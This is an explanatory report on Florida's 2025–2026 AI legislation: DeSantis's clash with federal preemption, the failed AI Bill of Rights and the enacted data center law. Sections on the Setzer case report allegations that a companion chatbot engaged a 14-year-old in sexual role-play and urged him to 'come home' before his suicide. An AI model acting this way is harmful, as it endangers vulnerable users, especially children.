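# Ron DeSantis's Florida AI proposals and his opposition to federal preemption

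## What did DeSantis propose, and what was he objecting to?

In December 2025 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, asked his state's legislature to regulate artificial intelligence. He proposed protections for consumers and children, which he called an AI Bill of Rights, and limits on hyperscale data centers, the very large computing sites that companies use to train and run AI models. President Donald Trump, also a Republican, was then trying to stop states from passing such laws. The data center part became law in May 2026, with amendments. The Florida Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights twice, but it died in the House both times.

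DeSantis's dispute with the federal government was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override state laws where it has the power to legislate. It can replace them with a federal rule or just forbid the states to act. A president cannot do either alone. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. It binds them, within the limits of existing law, but does not repeal state statutes. It can still affect a state, because federal agencies bring lawsuits and distribute money.

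Federal preemption could displace laws in many states. LexisNexis (2025), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 40 states enacted AI laws in 2025 alone. AI companies and their allies call the result a patchwork, meaning that a company faces different rules in each state where it does business.

### The moratorium of summer 2025

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested it at a hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules. House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Its supporters in the Senate changed it so that only states that backed off regulating AI would get certain federal subsidies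 for broadband internet or AI infrastructure.

Much of the resistance came from Trump's own party. On June 27, 2025, seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that the provision would suspend state protections for a decade while the country waited for federal rules that had not been written. DeSantis did not sign the letter, but he had separately told reporters that the provision would hinder states' ability to regulate AI (Green, *DeSantis opposes proposed AI restrictions in new Senate bill*).

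Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, though the idea had more support than that margin suggests. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a last-minute deal between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' voices. Blackburn pulled out and joined a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, in moving to delete the whole provision. After the deal collapsed, Cruz also voted to delete it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against, and he opposed the wider bill anyway. Trump signed the package on July 4. *Taking Issue with ‘Tech Overlords’* (Turner, 2025) reports that the ALFA Institute, a tech accelerator chaired by a former Republican Speaker of the US House, was soon promising that preemption would "live to fight another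 day."

DeSantis had not yet said what he wanted Florida to do instead. On June 30 he vetoed a bill, passed with one dissenting vote, that would have required a state agency to study AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that the report would probably be obsolete by the time it came out. A week later in Jacksonville, he said the state would develop "a coherent approach" and could not hand control to "a bunch of tech overlords," but he offered few details. On September 5, at a gathering of the State Freedom Caucus, he promised an "individual bill of rights" against the harms of AI (NTD, *DeSantis Announces ‘Individual Bill of Rights’ to Protect Floridians From AI*, 2025).

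### The second attempt, and the executive order

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were considering reviving preemption by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The next day, Trump called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." He argued that overregulation threatened an engine of economic growth and that some states were forcing liberal ideology into AI models (quoted in Bussey, 2025, *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations*).

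DeSantis answered on X the same day, Tuesday, November 18. Fox Business and others later quoted his legal arguments, but these first posts were about policy. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-monitoring group, reproduced them at length. "Stripping states of jurisdiction to regulate AI is a subsidy to Big Tech," DeSantis wrote. He said states would be unable to guard against online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, violations of intellectual property, and data centers' demands on power and water. He also called it federal overreach to deny people the chance to steer such a large change through self-government. In a separate post that day, he predicted that AI would harm children as social media had, because companies want their products to be as addictive as possible. Much of the December package already appears in these posts. He listed censorship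 first and children second, but by December he was giving children far more attention.

Other Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected that week. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) reports that DeSantis also called "sneaking" the measure into the defense bill an insult to voters. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the place for it, and the text negotiators released on December 7 had no moratorium.

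The White House was also preparing an executive order. News outlets had published a leaked draft in November, and on Monday, December 8, Trump announced that he would sign an order that week. "There must be only One Rulebook," he wrote, if the United States was to keep its lead in AI, and he complained that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. According to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025), the leaked draft would put some broadband money at risk and direct federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but it would neither ban those laws nor set a national standard.

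DeSantis replied within the day that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. Congress "could, theoretically," do so, he wrote, but it had offered no coherent regulatory plan and had only tried to impose a ten-year block on state rules, which he called "an AI amnesty." WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention* carries the post. His objection to the order was legal, while his objection to Congress's approach was mainly about policy, because it would remove the states' rules without replacing them. A federal law with real protections would have met much of the policy objection, though not his wish to have Florida decide for itself.

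Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. Its operative sections instruct federal officials, and the first directs the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### From The Villages to Florida Atlantic University

DeSantis had announced his own plan on December 4, a week before the signing, at The Villages, a large retirement community in central Florida. Scalise had given up on the defense bill two days earlier, and the Florida Phoenix reported, in a story Route Fifty republished as *‘Age of darkness and deceit’*, that the plan for an executive order also appeared to be dead. DeSantis still attacked the ten-year moratorium, saying it would put "every state in handcuffs" and might be unconstitutional. He feared that AI, if handled badly, could "set off an age of darkness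 and deceit."

Megan Garcia, an Orlando mother, stood beside DeSantis. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. Garcia says the chatbot engaged him in sexual role-play and urged him to "come home" to it, and she has sued the company. In June, she had written to Congress that a moratorium on state AI laws would give AI companies a license to market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability."

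The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) proposes an AI Bill of Rights and rules for data centers. The AI Bill of Rights would give parents access to and control over their children's chatbot conversations, require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, restrict the use of a person's name or likeness without consent, and protect personal data. It would also bar AI from posing as a licensed therapist, stop insurers from denying claims based solely on AI, and keep Chinese-made AI tools out of state and local government. The data center rules would prohibit utilities from charging residents more to support hyperscale sites, deny the sites taxpayer subsidies, let local governments refuse them, and protect water supplies and farmland. The announcement only outlined the legislation, and DeSantis had not yet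 named a lawmaker to sponsor it.

On December 15, four days after Trump signed the order, DeSantis gave his fullest reply at a Florida Atlantic University roundtable with parents who described how chatbots had harmed their children. Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order* quotes him as saying that preemption takes an act of Congress and that Florida clearly had "a right to do this." He added that the order, even read broadly, was consistent with his plans and encouraged states to do much of what he proposed. This overstated the order's support, since Trump only told the aides drafting a federal bill to leave state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure alone. DeSantis also said Florida would be "well-positioned" to win if the Justice Department sued anyway, a remark that The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s order,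 DeSantis says* gives in full.

### A former rival in his last year

DeSantis ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination and lost. When these events took place, he was near the end of his second term, and Florida law barred him from seeking a third in 2026. He used part of his last state-of-the-state address, which opened the January 2026 legislative session, to renew his call for AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026).

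DeSantis was careful not to attack Trump in his public remarks on the executive order. "I'm not concerned about the recent executive order," he said on December 15, explaining that it did not apply directly to the states. He criticized Congress and the technology companies that day instead. In remarks that Creative Loafing Tampa Bay printed, he shared Trump's complaint about liberal states, saying that he too disliked California's "woke" rules but that this was no reason to take away Florida's rights. He did not defer to Trump on everything, and StateScoop described him that month as having criticized the president on a number of matters.

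The NBC News report *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism* concluded that both conviction and ambition drove his stance. It drew on eight sources, most of whom had worked for his administration or campaigns. One longtime adviser called the stance "kind of a no-brainer" because Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the leading contenders for the 2028 nomination, were firmly pro-AI, and DeSantis needed to stay relevant. Many of the sources spoke anonymously, and advisers tend to explain decisions as strategy. But DeSantis had been regulating technology companies for years, which fits a real interest in the subject.

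Some on the right criticized his position. In *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation, Not Regulate It* (2025), which the American Enterprise Institute published four days after the announcement, Mark Jamison asked why a governor known for freeing markets was drifting toward "the regulatory reflexes" of California and New York.

His earlier laws had mostly concerned social media. One lets Floridians sue platforms over certain kinds of censorship and fines companies that remove political candidates; the state defended it as far as the US Supreme Court, which sent the case back to a lower court in 2024. Another, HB 3, restricts young minors' access to social media. A federal court blocked it, but a stay allowed the state to begin enforcing it shortly before the Villages event (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Announces Plan for Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*). In 2025 DeSantis signed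 a measure against deepfakes, here meaning altered pictures of real people made without their consent. The new proposal's name also had a precedent in the "Digital Bill of Rights" he proposed in February 2023, which covered personal data, children's safety online and search engines (Hartsfield, 2023, *Florida Governor Announces New Privacy Push*).

### How a bill passes in Florida, or doesn't

A Florida governor can propose a law but needs a legislator to sponsor it. The bill goes to one or more committees, then to a vote of the full chamber, and then through the same steps in the other chamber. If both the House and the Senate pass it, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He has seven days to act while the Legislature is in session and 15 if it has adjourned. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

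Most bills never get that far. In 2020 members filed 3,578 bills and passed 210, according to a Florida Chamber of Commerce count cited by the Miami Herald. Many of the rest died without anyone voting them down, because the regular session lasts 60 days and a bill that nobody takes up in that time lapses.

According to the Florida Engineering Society's *How the Legislative Process Works*, the Speaker of the Florida House decides what business comes before the chamber, sends each bill to its committees, allots the committees their meeting time and picks their chairs. He can stop a bill by leaving it off the schedule, even if most members would have voted for it. The Senate president has similar powers in his own chamber but cannot force a vote in the House. The governor can call lawmakers back for a special session as often as he likes, but he cannot make the Speaker schedule anything.

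Both presiding officers gave some sign of their views on December 8, the day of Trump's "One Rulebook" post. Senate President Ben Albritton wanted to read the order first. He praised Trump's "global" perspective on AI and national defense, and said he appreciated the governor's concern for individual Floridians' liberties. House Speaker Daniel Perez had several committees looking at AI that week, but his spokeswoman said any discussion of a larger regulatory framework belonged "at the federal level not in the states."

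## What would the AI Bill of Rights have required, and why did the Florida House block it?

Tom Leek, a Republican state senator from Ormond Beach, filed the governor's proposal as Senate Bill 482 on December 22, 2025. In the law review post *Mind the Gap*, Martinez wrote that the bill as filed was at its core an attempt to define a series of rights for Floridians. The version that the Florida Senate passed in March 2026, *CS for SB 482* (2026), lists twelve rights. They include residents' rights to supervise their children's use of AI, to know whether they are talking to a human being, and to know whether AI helped make a political advertisement.

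But the same section bars courts from reading the list as creating "new or independent rights or entitlements," and residents can exercise the rights only under existing law. The right concerning political advertisements refers to a disclaimer rule that Florida adopted in 2024. Another right, to stop a companion chatbot from playing a copyrighted character, has no matching duty elsewhere in the bill, so a copyright owner would still have had to rely on federal law. The bill's later sections would have changed the law by putting duties on companies, agencies and schools.

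### A 14-year-old opens an account

The strictest duties fell on platforms that offer companion chatbots. The bill defined these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue tailored to the user. It exempted customer-service bots, workplace tools, classroom tools and simple voice assistants. It also exempted bots in video games and theme parks, as long as they kept to the game or the park and avoided subjects such as self-harm. Character.AI's chatbots fit the definition well. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify, because the answer depends largely on whether it asks about feelings without a prompt.

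If a 14-year-old tries to open an account on such a platform, the platform must refuse unless a parent or guardian consents. The bill names no method for checking the child's age or the parent's identity, although Florida's 2024 law on pornographic websites prescribes age verification. If the child opens an account with a false birth date, the platform must close it once it starts treating the user as a minor when targeting content or advertising. The child then has 90 days to dispute the closure.

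If the parent consents, the platform must let the parent get copies of all past and present conversations, limit the hours and days of use, and cut off contact with other account holders. It must promptly alert the parent if the child tells the chatbot he wants to harm himself or anyone else. At the start of a conversation and at least once an hour after that, the platform must remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must close the account within five business days if the child asks, or ten if the parent asks, and then delete the child's personal information unless the law requires the platform to keep it.

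The Department of Legal Affairs, which the state attorney general heads, could have sued a platform that knowingly or recklessly broke these rules for up to $50,000 per violation, and for punitive damages where there was a consistent pattern. The department could have chosen to give the platform 45 days to fix the problem first, unless the platform had willfully or knowingly disregarded the child's age. If the fix was satisfactory, the department could not have sued over that violation. The child could also have claimed up to $10,000 plus legal costs, in a suit brought within a year of learning of the violation. The bill left other legal remedies open, so a parent could still have sued over a child's death.

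### The duties that reached beyond children

The bill would have required anyone who made a bot available to people in Florida to tell all users, not only minors, at the start and every hour that they were not talking to a human. Bots used only by a business's own employees were exempt. The department would not have had to show that an operator broke this rule knowingly or recklessly, though the same 45-day option and $50,000 ceiling applied. Only the department could have sued. For these cases, the bill also removed exemptions for banks and insurers in the state's consumer-protection act.

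The bill would have barred an "artificial intelligence technology company" from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless the company had first removed anything that could link the data to a person or device, or unless federal law specifically authorized the disclosure. The definition of such a company included any business that "implements" AI.

Florida already let people sue over commercial use of their name or picture without consent. The bill would have extended this right to likenesses created by generative AI, with an exception for news reports. It would also have barred state and local governments from contracting for AI with any vendor that is owned or controlled by a "foreign country of concern" or has its legal home or main office in one. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria. Vendors would have had to sign an affidavit under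 penalty of perjury.

The bill would have barred public and private schools from giving students AI teaching tools before sixth grade unless staff supervised the use or the student needed the tool for translation or a disability. In every grade, schools would have had to notify parents, let them opt out and give them a way to see the student's account. This part of the bill set no fines.

### What happened to the governor's nine points

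The school rules were an addition. DeSantis's December announcement had nine points on AI, and the Senate's text treated them unevenly.

| DeSantis's proposal, December 2025 | The Senate's text, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reenact protections against deepfakes and explicit material | Mentioned in the list of rights, with no new rule |
| Keep DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools out of government | Changed to a ban on contracts with vendors tied to seven countries |
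| Require consent to use a person's name, image or likeness | Kept for commercial uses |
| Tell consumers when they are dealing with AI | Kept, with hourly reminders |
| Bar AI from providing "licensed" therapy or counseling | Dropped |
| Give parents access to a child's chats with a large language model, and control over them | Kept, but only for companion chatbots |
| Keep data that people enter into AI secure and private | Weakened; the specific safeguards cover only data stripped of identities |
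| Stop companies from selling or sharing identifying data | Kept |
| Stop insurers from denying claims on AI's word alone | Dropped |

The governor wanted agencies to stop using Chinese AI tools, whoever supplied them. The bill instead based its restrictions on the vendor's ownership and location, so an American company could apparently have sold an agency a product built on a Chinese model.

Other bills took up the two points that the Senate dropped. According to the Florida Senate's *HB 281* (2025) page, House members filed a bill in October 2025, before DeSantis announced his plan, to ban AI in psychology, counseling and related practice. It died in a House subcommittee. The House voted 108 to 0 on March 5 for a bill on AI in insurance claims, but that bill died in the Senate, according to the Florida Senate (2026) bill history.

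### The Setzer case as evidence

Supporters argued mainly from individual tragedies, above all the death of Sewell Setzer. Leek introduced the bill on the Senate floor by reciting "Come home, my sweet king," which he said the chatbot had told Setzer when the boy began considering suicide (Russon, 2026, *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*).

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, had sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in federal court in October 2024. She alleged that the product was defectively designed and that the companies' negligence led to her son's death. The judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025. In January 2026, two months before the Senate vote, the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The conversations were evidence of what the chatbot told a child, but no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death or whether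 the companies were liable for it.

The bill would have substantially increased parental oversight for a boy in his position. A parent who had consented to the account could have read the conversations and would have been due an alert when he wrote about harming himself. But the duty to keep a chatbot from producing "materials harmful to minors" used the definition in Florida's pornography law, which covers only sexual content. The duty would have applied to the sexual role-play that Garcia described, but not to a chatbot that encouraged suicide. California's companion chatbot law goes further by requiring operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to refer users at risk to crisis services.

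### Speech, age checks and cost

To keep out children whose parents have not agreed, a platform has to work out which users are children. That may mean asking adults to prove their age before they can talk to a chatbot. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which Senate staff wrote for the April version of the bill, sets out the constitutional problem. The US Supreme Court has generally rejected age checks on adults' access to lawful content when a less restrictive tool, such as a parental filter, would do. Lower courts have also been wary of consent rules. A federal court in Ohio reasoned that a state's power to help parents enforce their own prohibitions does not imply a power to stop children from hearing or saying anything without their parents' prior consent.

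On the other side, the staff noted that in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify their users' ages, finding the burden on adults incidental, and that some experts think the checks have become much less intrusive. The Texas ruling only partly supports the bill, though, because most conversations with a companion chatbot are not pornography.

A closer comparison is HB 3, Florida's social media law for minors. SB 482 copied many of its provisions, including the 90-day dispute period, the deadlines for closing accounts and both money penalties. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, challenged HB 3 in October 2024. In April 2026, Florida Senate staff wrote that the case was still before the federal appeals court. SB 482 would have required parental consent up to age 17, while HB 3 requires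 it only at 14 and 15 and bars younger children. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the Constitution. Early in Garcia's case, the judge declined to rule that it does.

The sponsors had a partial answer on age checks, because the bill punished only knowing or reckless violations of the rules for minors. A platform that made an honest mistake about a user's age would probably have been safe. But the bill prescribed no method for checking age, which left it unclear what counted as reckless, so a cautious company might well have checked everyone.

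Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026), a tribute to the Speaker who blocked the bill, called it "troublingly broad and vague." The data rule best supports that charge. It had no exception for customer consent, and it defined a user as anyone in Florida who visits a website or opens an app. Read literally, it would have barred a shop that used AI for anything from giving a customer's address to a delivery company. The department could have written narrower rules, and probably would have, but businesses would have had to rely on it to do so.

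Nobody estimated the cost to companies. The staff analysis noted only that they would have to implement the bill. It projected that the department would enforce the bill with existing resources.

### Two votes in the Senate, none in the House

Despite these objections, the Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 on March 4, according to the Florida Senate (2026) history. ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House* (2026) reported on February 20 that no committee had heard the House version, HB 1395. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, wrote that Speaker Daniel Perez had sent it "through four committees," which must mean that he assigned it to four. Both versions died when the session ended on March 13.

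DeSantis then added the bill to a special session he had called for late April to redraw the state's congressional districts. Days before the session opened, he told reporters in Jacksonville that voters would not accept the House's inaction and would ask why members were "siding with big tech against the people of this state," according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). On April 28 the Senate passed the revived bill, SB 2-D, 37 to 1, but Perez had already announced that morning that the House would take up only the map.

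His stated reason was that nobody had filed a bill on the subject before the session began (quoted in Mitchell, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, 2026). That was true only of the House, because Senate staff had finished their analysis of SB 2-D four days earlier. DeSantis accused the House of "political shenanigans" and of caving to Big Tech (Axios, *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills*, 2026).

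### Perez's reasons

Perez had given better reasons during the regular session. He argued that the federal government should get "first dibs" on AI, and his spokeswoman added that states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on it. He also told reporters, "I have massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech." According to the Miami Herald, he added that the state had not gotten even "old school tech" right.

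The second argument deserves more attention than it got. SB 482 would have required the attorney general's lawyers to decide what "reasonable measures" a chatbot company should take, judge whether data could still identify someone, and write rules on both, without new staff or money. The drafting also had a flaw. The bill let companies defend themselves by citing "the National Institute of Standards and Technology AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001," as though that were one document, but the first is a voluntary US government framework and the second is a separate international standard. The White House had also sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework on March 20. Congress might soon have overridden the Florida law, so a Speaker could reasonably think that companies would be building consent systems for rules that might not last.

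Waiting also carried risks, because children were already using the products and no comprehensive federal AI law existed. The House also applied the principle unevenly. It had voted unanimously for the insurance bill the day after the Senate passed SB 482, and it also passed DeSantis's data center bill. Perez could answer that states have always regulated insurance, utilities and land use, while chatbots are a national product. That distinction is reasonable, but it is somewhat inconsistent with doubts about "anything in tech."

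Politics surely played a part. The Miami Herald described Perez as locked in a feud with DeSantis. On April 28, Perez discarded both the AI bill and the governor's vaccine exemptions, which were unrelated to federal AI policy.

### The White House and the Speaker

The Daily Signal, citing unnamed sources, also reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. A White House official did not directly deny the contact, but replied that the administration supported AI rules that protect minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed."

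The report rests only on anonymous accounts, but it is plausible because the White House opposed a Utah AI bill the same winter. In a letter obtained by the Daily Signal, the White House told a Republican lawmaker that it was "categorically opposed" to his bill, which would have made large AI developers publish safety and child-protection plans. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the bill died and that a local advocate who had backed it blamed the White House memo.

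Even if the contact took place, it probably did not change Perez's mind. A source close to House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed the bill beforehand, which fits his office's December 8 statement. White House pressure may have made it harder for him to compromise later. It also meant that Perez, a Republican Speaker defying a Republican governor, could say he was siding with the president.

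### A new Speaker

The bill's classroom rules failed with the rest of it, but in August 2026 the state brought in AI rules for its schools and universities. After the November elections, Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, succeeded Perez as Speaker. On November 17 he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, contrasted this with the chamber's two years of deferring to the federal government. Soule (2026), in *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*, reports that AI is also among the priorities that Garrison and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, set for the next two years.

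Garrison's call for urgency does not commit the House to the text of SB 482, or to any chatbot bill. Garrison was standing next to Perez on April 28 when Perez told the press that the House would not take up the AI bill. A photograph with WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) shows them together.

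## What does Florida's data center law require, and how does it differ from the proposal?

The Florida House let the AI Bill of Rights die but passed the other half of DeSantis's package, SB 484. The bill, sponsored by Senator Bryan Avila of Miami Springs, mainly addresses who pays to supply electricity to very large users. It also covers water, land use and secrecy around new projects.

### How one customer can raise other people's bills

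A regulated electric utility recovers what it spends on lines and power plants, plus a profit, through its customers' rates. Florida's Public Service Commission approves those rates. When a hyperscale data center asks for power, the utility may have to build transmission lines and generating capacity largely for that one customer, and it expects to recover the cost over decades. Synapse (2026), in a guide for New Mexico's utility regulator, warns that such customers may cut back or leave before the utility has recovered its investment, because of bankruptcy, new technology or a change in business conditions. The unrecovered investment is called a stranded cost. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, notes that ratepayers can end up paying it.

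Costs can also shift while the data center is running. Utilities charge the same rates to all customers in a class. If those rates reflect the average cost of older equipment, a new customer that needs a new power plant may pay less than the utility spends to serve it.

A hypothetical example shows both problems. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines and a power plant for one data center and plans to recover the money over 20 years, or $30 million a year if we ignore interest and profit. Its only other customers are a million households.

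| Illustrative case | Data center pays | Households pay | Cost to each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays only $20 million a year, under an ordinary business rate | $400 million | $200 million | $10 a year for 20 years |
| It pays in full but leaves after five years, with no exit fee | $150 million | $450 million | $30 a year for 15 years |
| It leaves after five years, and its contract makes it pay the rest | $600 million | Nothing | Nothing |

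The contract in the last row protects households only if the company can pay, so regulators often ask for collateral, such as a deposit or a bank guarantee. If the company posted $200 million and then went bankrupt, the utility would still be short $250 million, which its shareholders or its other customers would have to cover.

A large customer can also lower other people's bills. If the data center paid $35 million a year, the extra $5 million could go toward parts of the grid that households would otherwise fund, saving each of them $5 a year.

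### What SB 484 requires

The law applies to large load customers, meaning any customer, whether a data center or a steel mill, with an expected monthly peak of 50 megawatts or more at a single location. The peak is the highest average load over 15 minutes. Fifty megawatts is about the average power use of tens of thousands of homes. The law combines the loads of companies that share a site and bars customers from splitting their supply into smaller connections to stay under the threshold. But it does not combine loads across separate sites, so a company could run several 40-megawatt data centers without becoming a large load customer.

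Each investor-owned electric utility had to file a tariff for large load customers by October 1, 2026. A tariff is a utility's official schedule of charges and conditions, and the commission must approve it. The final text, the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), requires the tariff to "reasonably ensure" that each large load customer pays its full cost of service, including its connection, the additional transmission and generation it needs, and operations and maintenance. The utility's customers in general may not bear the risk that a large load customer fails to pay.

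The commission may approve tools for this purpose, including advance payments for construction, minimum charges, financial guarantees and long contracts with exit fees. It may also approve "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for the capacity it reserved even if it does not use it. The law does not require any of these tools, but it does require that utilities remain free to cut power to large users when the grid is unstable or in an emergency.

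Utilities may not knowingly supply a large user that is owned or controlled by the government of a "foreign country of concern," the same category the AI Bill of Rights used. The ban also covers companies organized or headquartered in those countries, and their subsidiaries. It apparently would not cover an American company owned by a private Chinese investor.

The water rules apply to data centers that meet the same 50-megawatt threshold. Water management districts, the regional agencies that issue permits to draw water, must refuse a permit if the use would harm local water resources or local zoning prohibits it. They must grant one if the use is reasonable and beneficial, does not interfere with existing legal uses and is consistent with the public interest. Florida already applied that three-part test to other water users, so much of what SB 484 adds is procedure. Every application needs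 a hearing. An applicant that wants 100,000 gallons a day or more must account for all its water and submit a conservation plan that includes recycling its cooling water.

The data center must also use reclaimed water, meaning treated wastewater, in place of some or all of its fresh water where feasible. This requirement applies only if a suitable supply already reaches the property boundary, so a developer does not have to pay for a pipeline to a distant treatment plant.

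The law lets cities and counties keep their existing planning and zoning powers over large load customers. It also specifies that these customers are not electric substations, which state law makes hard for local governments to refuse.

SB 484's confidentiality rule is narrow. A company looking for a site in Florida can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans secret for 12 months, and most companies can then seek a 12-month extension. Under SB 484, data centers can't get the extension.

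### How much of the governor's plan survived

DeSantis's protection for residents' electricity bills survived best, although the law leaves the commission to decide whether a tariff meets the standard.

SB 484 omits DeSantis's proposal to deny data centers taxpayer subsidies and leaves Florida's existing tax incentive for them unchanged. PolitiFact examined that incentive after it came up in a July 2026 Republican debate in the governor's race.

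DeSantis proposed letting local governments refuse data centers. The law confirms the powers they already had, which may be enough to turn down a particular project, but it does not explicitly let them ban data centers altogether. The permit rules address his concern about water. For farmland, the law has no specific protection and only requires a state study that must recommend where data centers should go and how to limit their harm. The study is due by July 1, 2027, when DeSantis will be out of office. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Florida Senate Bill 484 Revisions to Regulations of Large Scale Data Centers*, expects that unfavorable findings could lead to further restrictions.

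### What the House changed

The Senate first passed the bill on February 26, 2026. The House rewrote parts of it in the last week of the session, and the Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026) lists the changes.

The House deleted a ban on nondisclosure agreements between public agencies and data center developers. An earlier committee version, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have voided such agreements and fined agencies up to $1,000 for signing them. The House also removed a duty to disclose information about data center projects. These changes weakened the bill because residents may now learn of a project only after officials have discussed it with the developer for months.

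The changes on electricity are harder to judge. The committee version required the commission to propose minimum standards by March 1, 2027, and gave utilities 60 days after the final rule to file tariffs that met them. The House dropped the rulemaking and required utilities to file by October 2026. This made the tariffs due sooner, but it let each utility write the first draft without detailed standards.

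The committee version also required financial guarantees and required the risk of nonpayment to be "minimized to the maximum extent practicable." The House replaced both with a flat rule that ratepayers may not bear the risk. The new wording is stricter about the result but omits the guarantees that would help achieve it.

The rewrite reportedly followed talks with the White House. The Senate staff's list does not show who asked for which change, so it is hard to tell how much the White House influenced it. The talks do not necessarily mean the White House opposed the proposal, since Trump had asked in his December order for a federal bill that left state rules on data center infrastructure alone.

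The House passed its version 92 to 16. The Senate accepted it 31 to 6 on March 13, the last day of the session, as reported in The Capitolist's *Legislature Approves Bill Placing Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). DeSantis signed it on May 7. The land-use provisions took effect immediately, and the electricity rules took effect on July 1.

### Does the law ask too much, or too little?

SB 484 does not ban new data centers, and a company that already planned to cover its own costs should lose little beyond the cost of posting collateral. Developers and their supporters say that data centers bring investment, construction jobs and property tax revenue, and that strict terms will push them to other states. Most of the jobs end when construction does, however, and a finished data center employs few people for its size. The Legislature had little Florida evidence on these claims when it imposed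 the rules, and it ordered the study of economic and tax effects in the same law.

The industry also disputes that data centers raise household bills. In March 2026 Duke Energy Florida, one of the state's largest utilities, told the commission that residential rates had not spiked in parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge new data centers (E&E News' *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates*). The Florida Senate's press release *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Data Centers* (2026) had claimed the opposite about two weeks earlier, saying that electricity costs had "skyrocket[ed]" in numerous states. Duke's evidence is relevant but limited, because a utility can take years to recover the cost of a new plant, and stranded costs appear only after a customer leaves.

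Byron Donalds, then the Republican frontrunner for governor, wrote in a July post that the law, SB 484, "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers." *Donalds says FL law will prevent electric bill hikes from data centers* (Putterman, 2026) rated this half true, because it is up to the commission to make large users pay their full cost. Two days before that post, Donalds had announced his own plan to protect local water and electricity from data centers, according to *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water* (Brown, 2026).

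The tariff rules also do not apply to city-owned utilities or rural electric cooperatives, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Does Florida law guarantee data centers will not raise utility rates?* (2026). A data center in one of their service areas could still shift costs to the utility's other customers unless the utility had its own protections.

The best reply to the critics is that a statute cannot set the right charge for a project that does not exist yet. The commission can look at each utility's costs, and consumer advocates can now hold the commission to a legal standard. Whether this works depends on how strictly the commission interprets "full cost of service."

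### Duke Energy's tariff

According to *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs* (Payne, 2026), Duke was the first investor-owned utility to file a plan under the law. It filed on April 22, before DeSantis signed the bill, having just withdrawn a plan from September 2025.

*Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a memo by the commission's staff, describes the terms. Large users would sign contracts with a minimum length, a minimum monthly bill, collateral and early-termination provisions. They would pay upfront the full estimated cost of extending service, plus a nonrefundable fee for their impact on the system. But they would buy power at Duke's existing business rates until its next rate case, the proceeding in which the commission resets a utility's charges. Duke's current rate settlement runs through 2027.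 The new terms would exempt large users already on Duke's system at the end of 2025.

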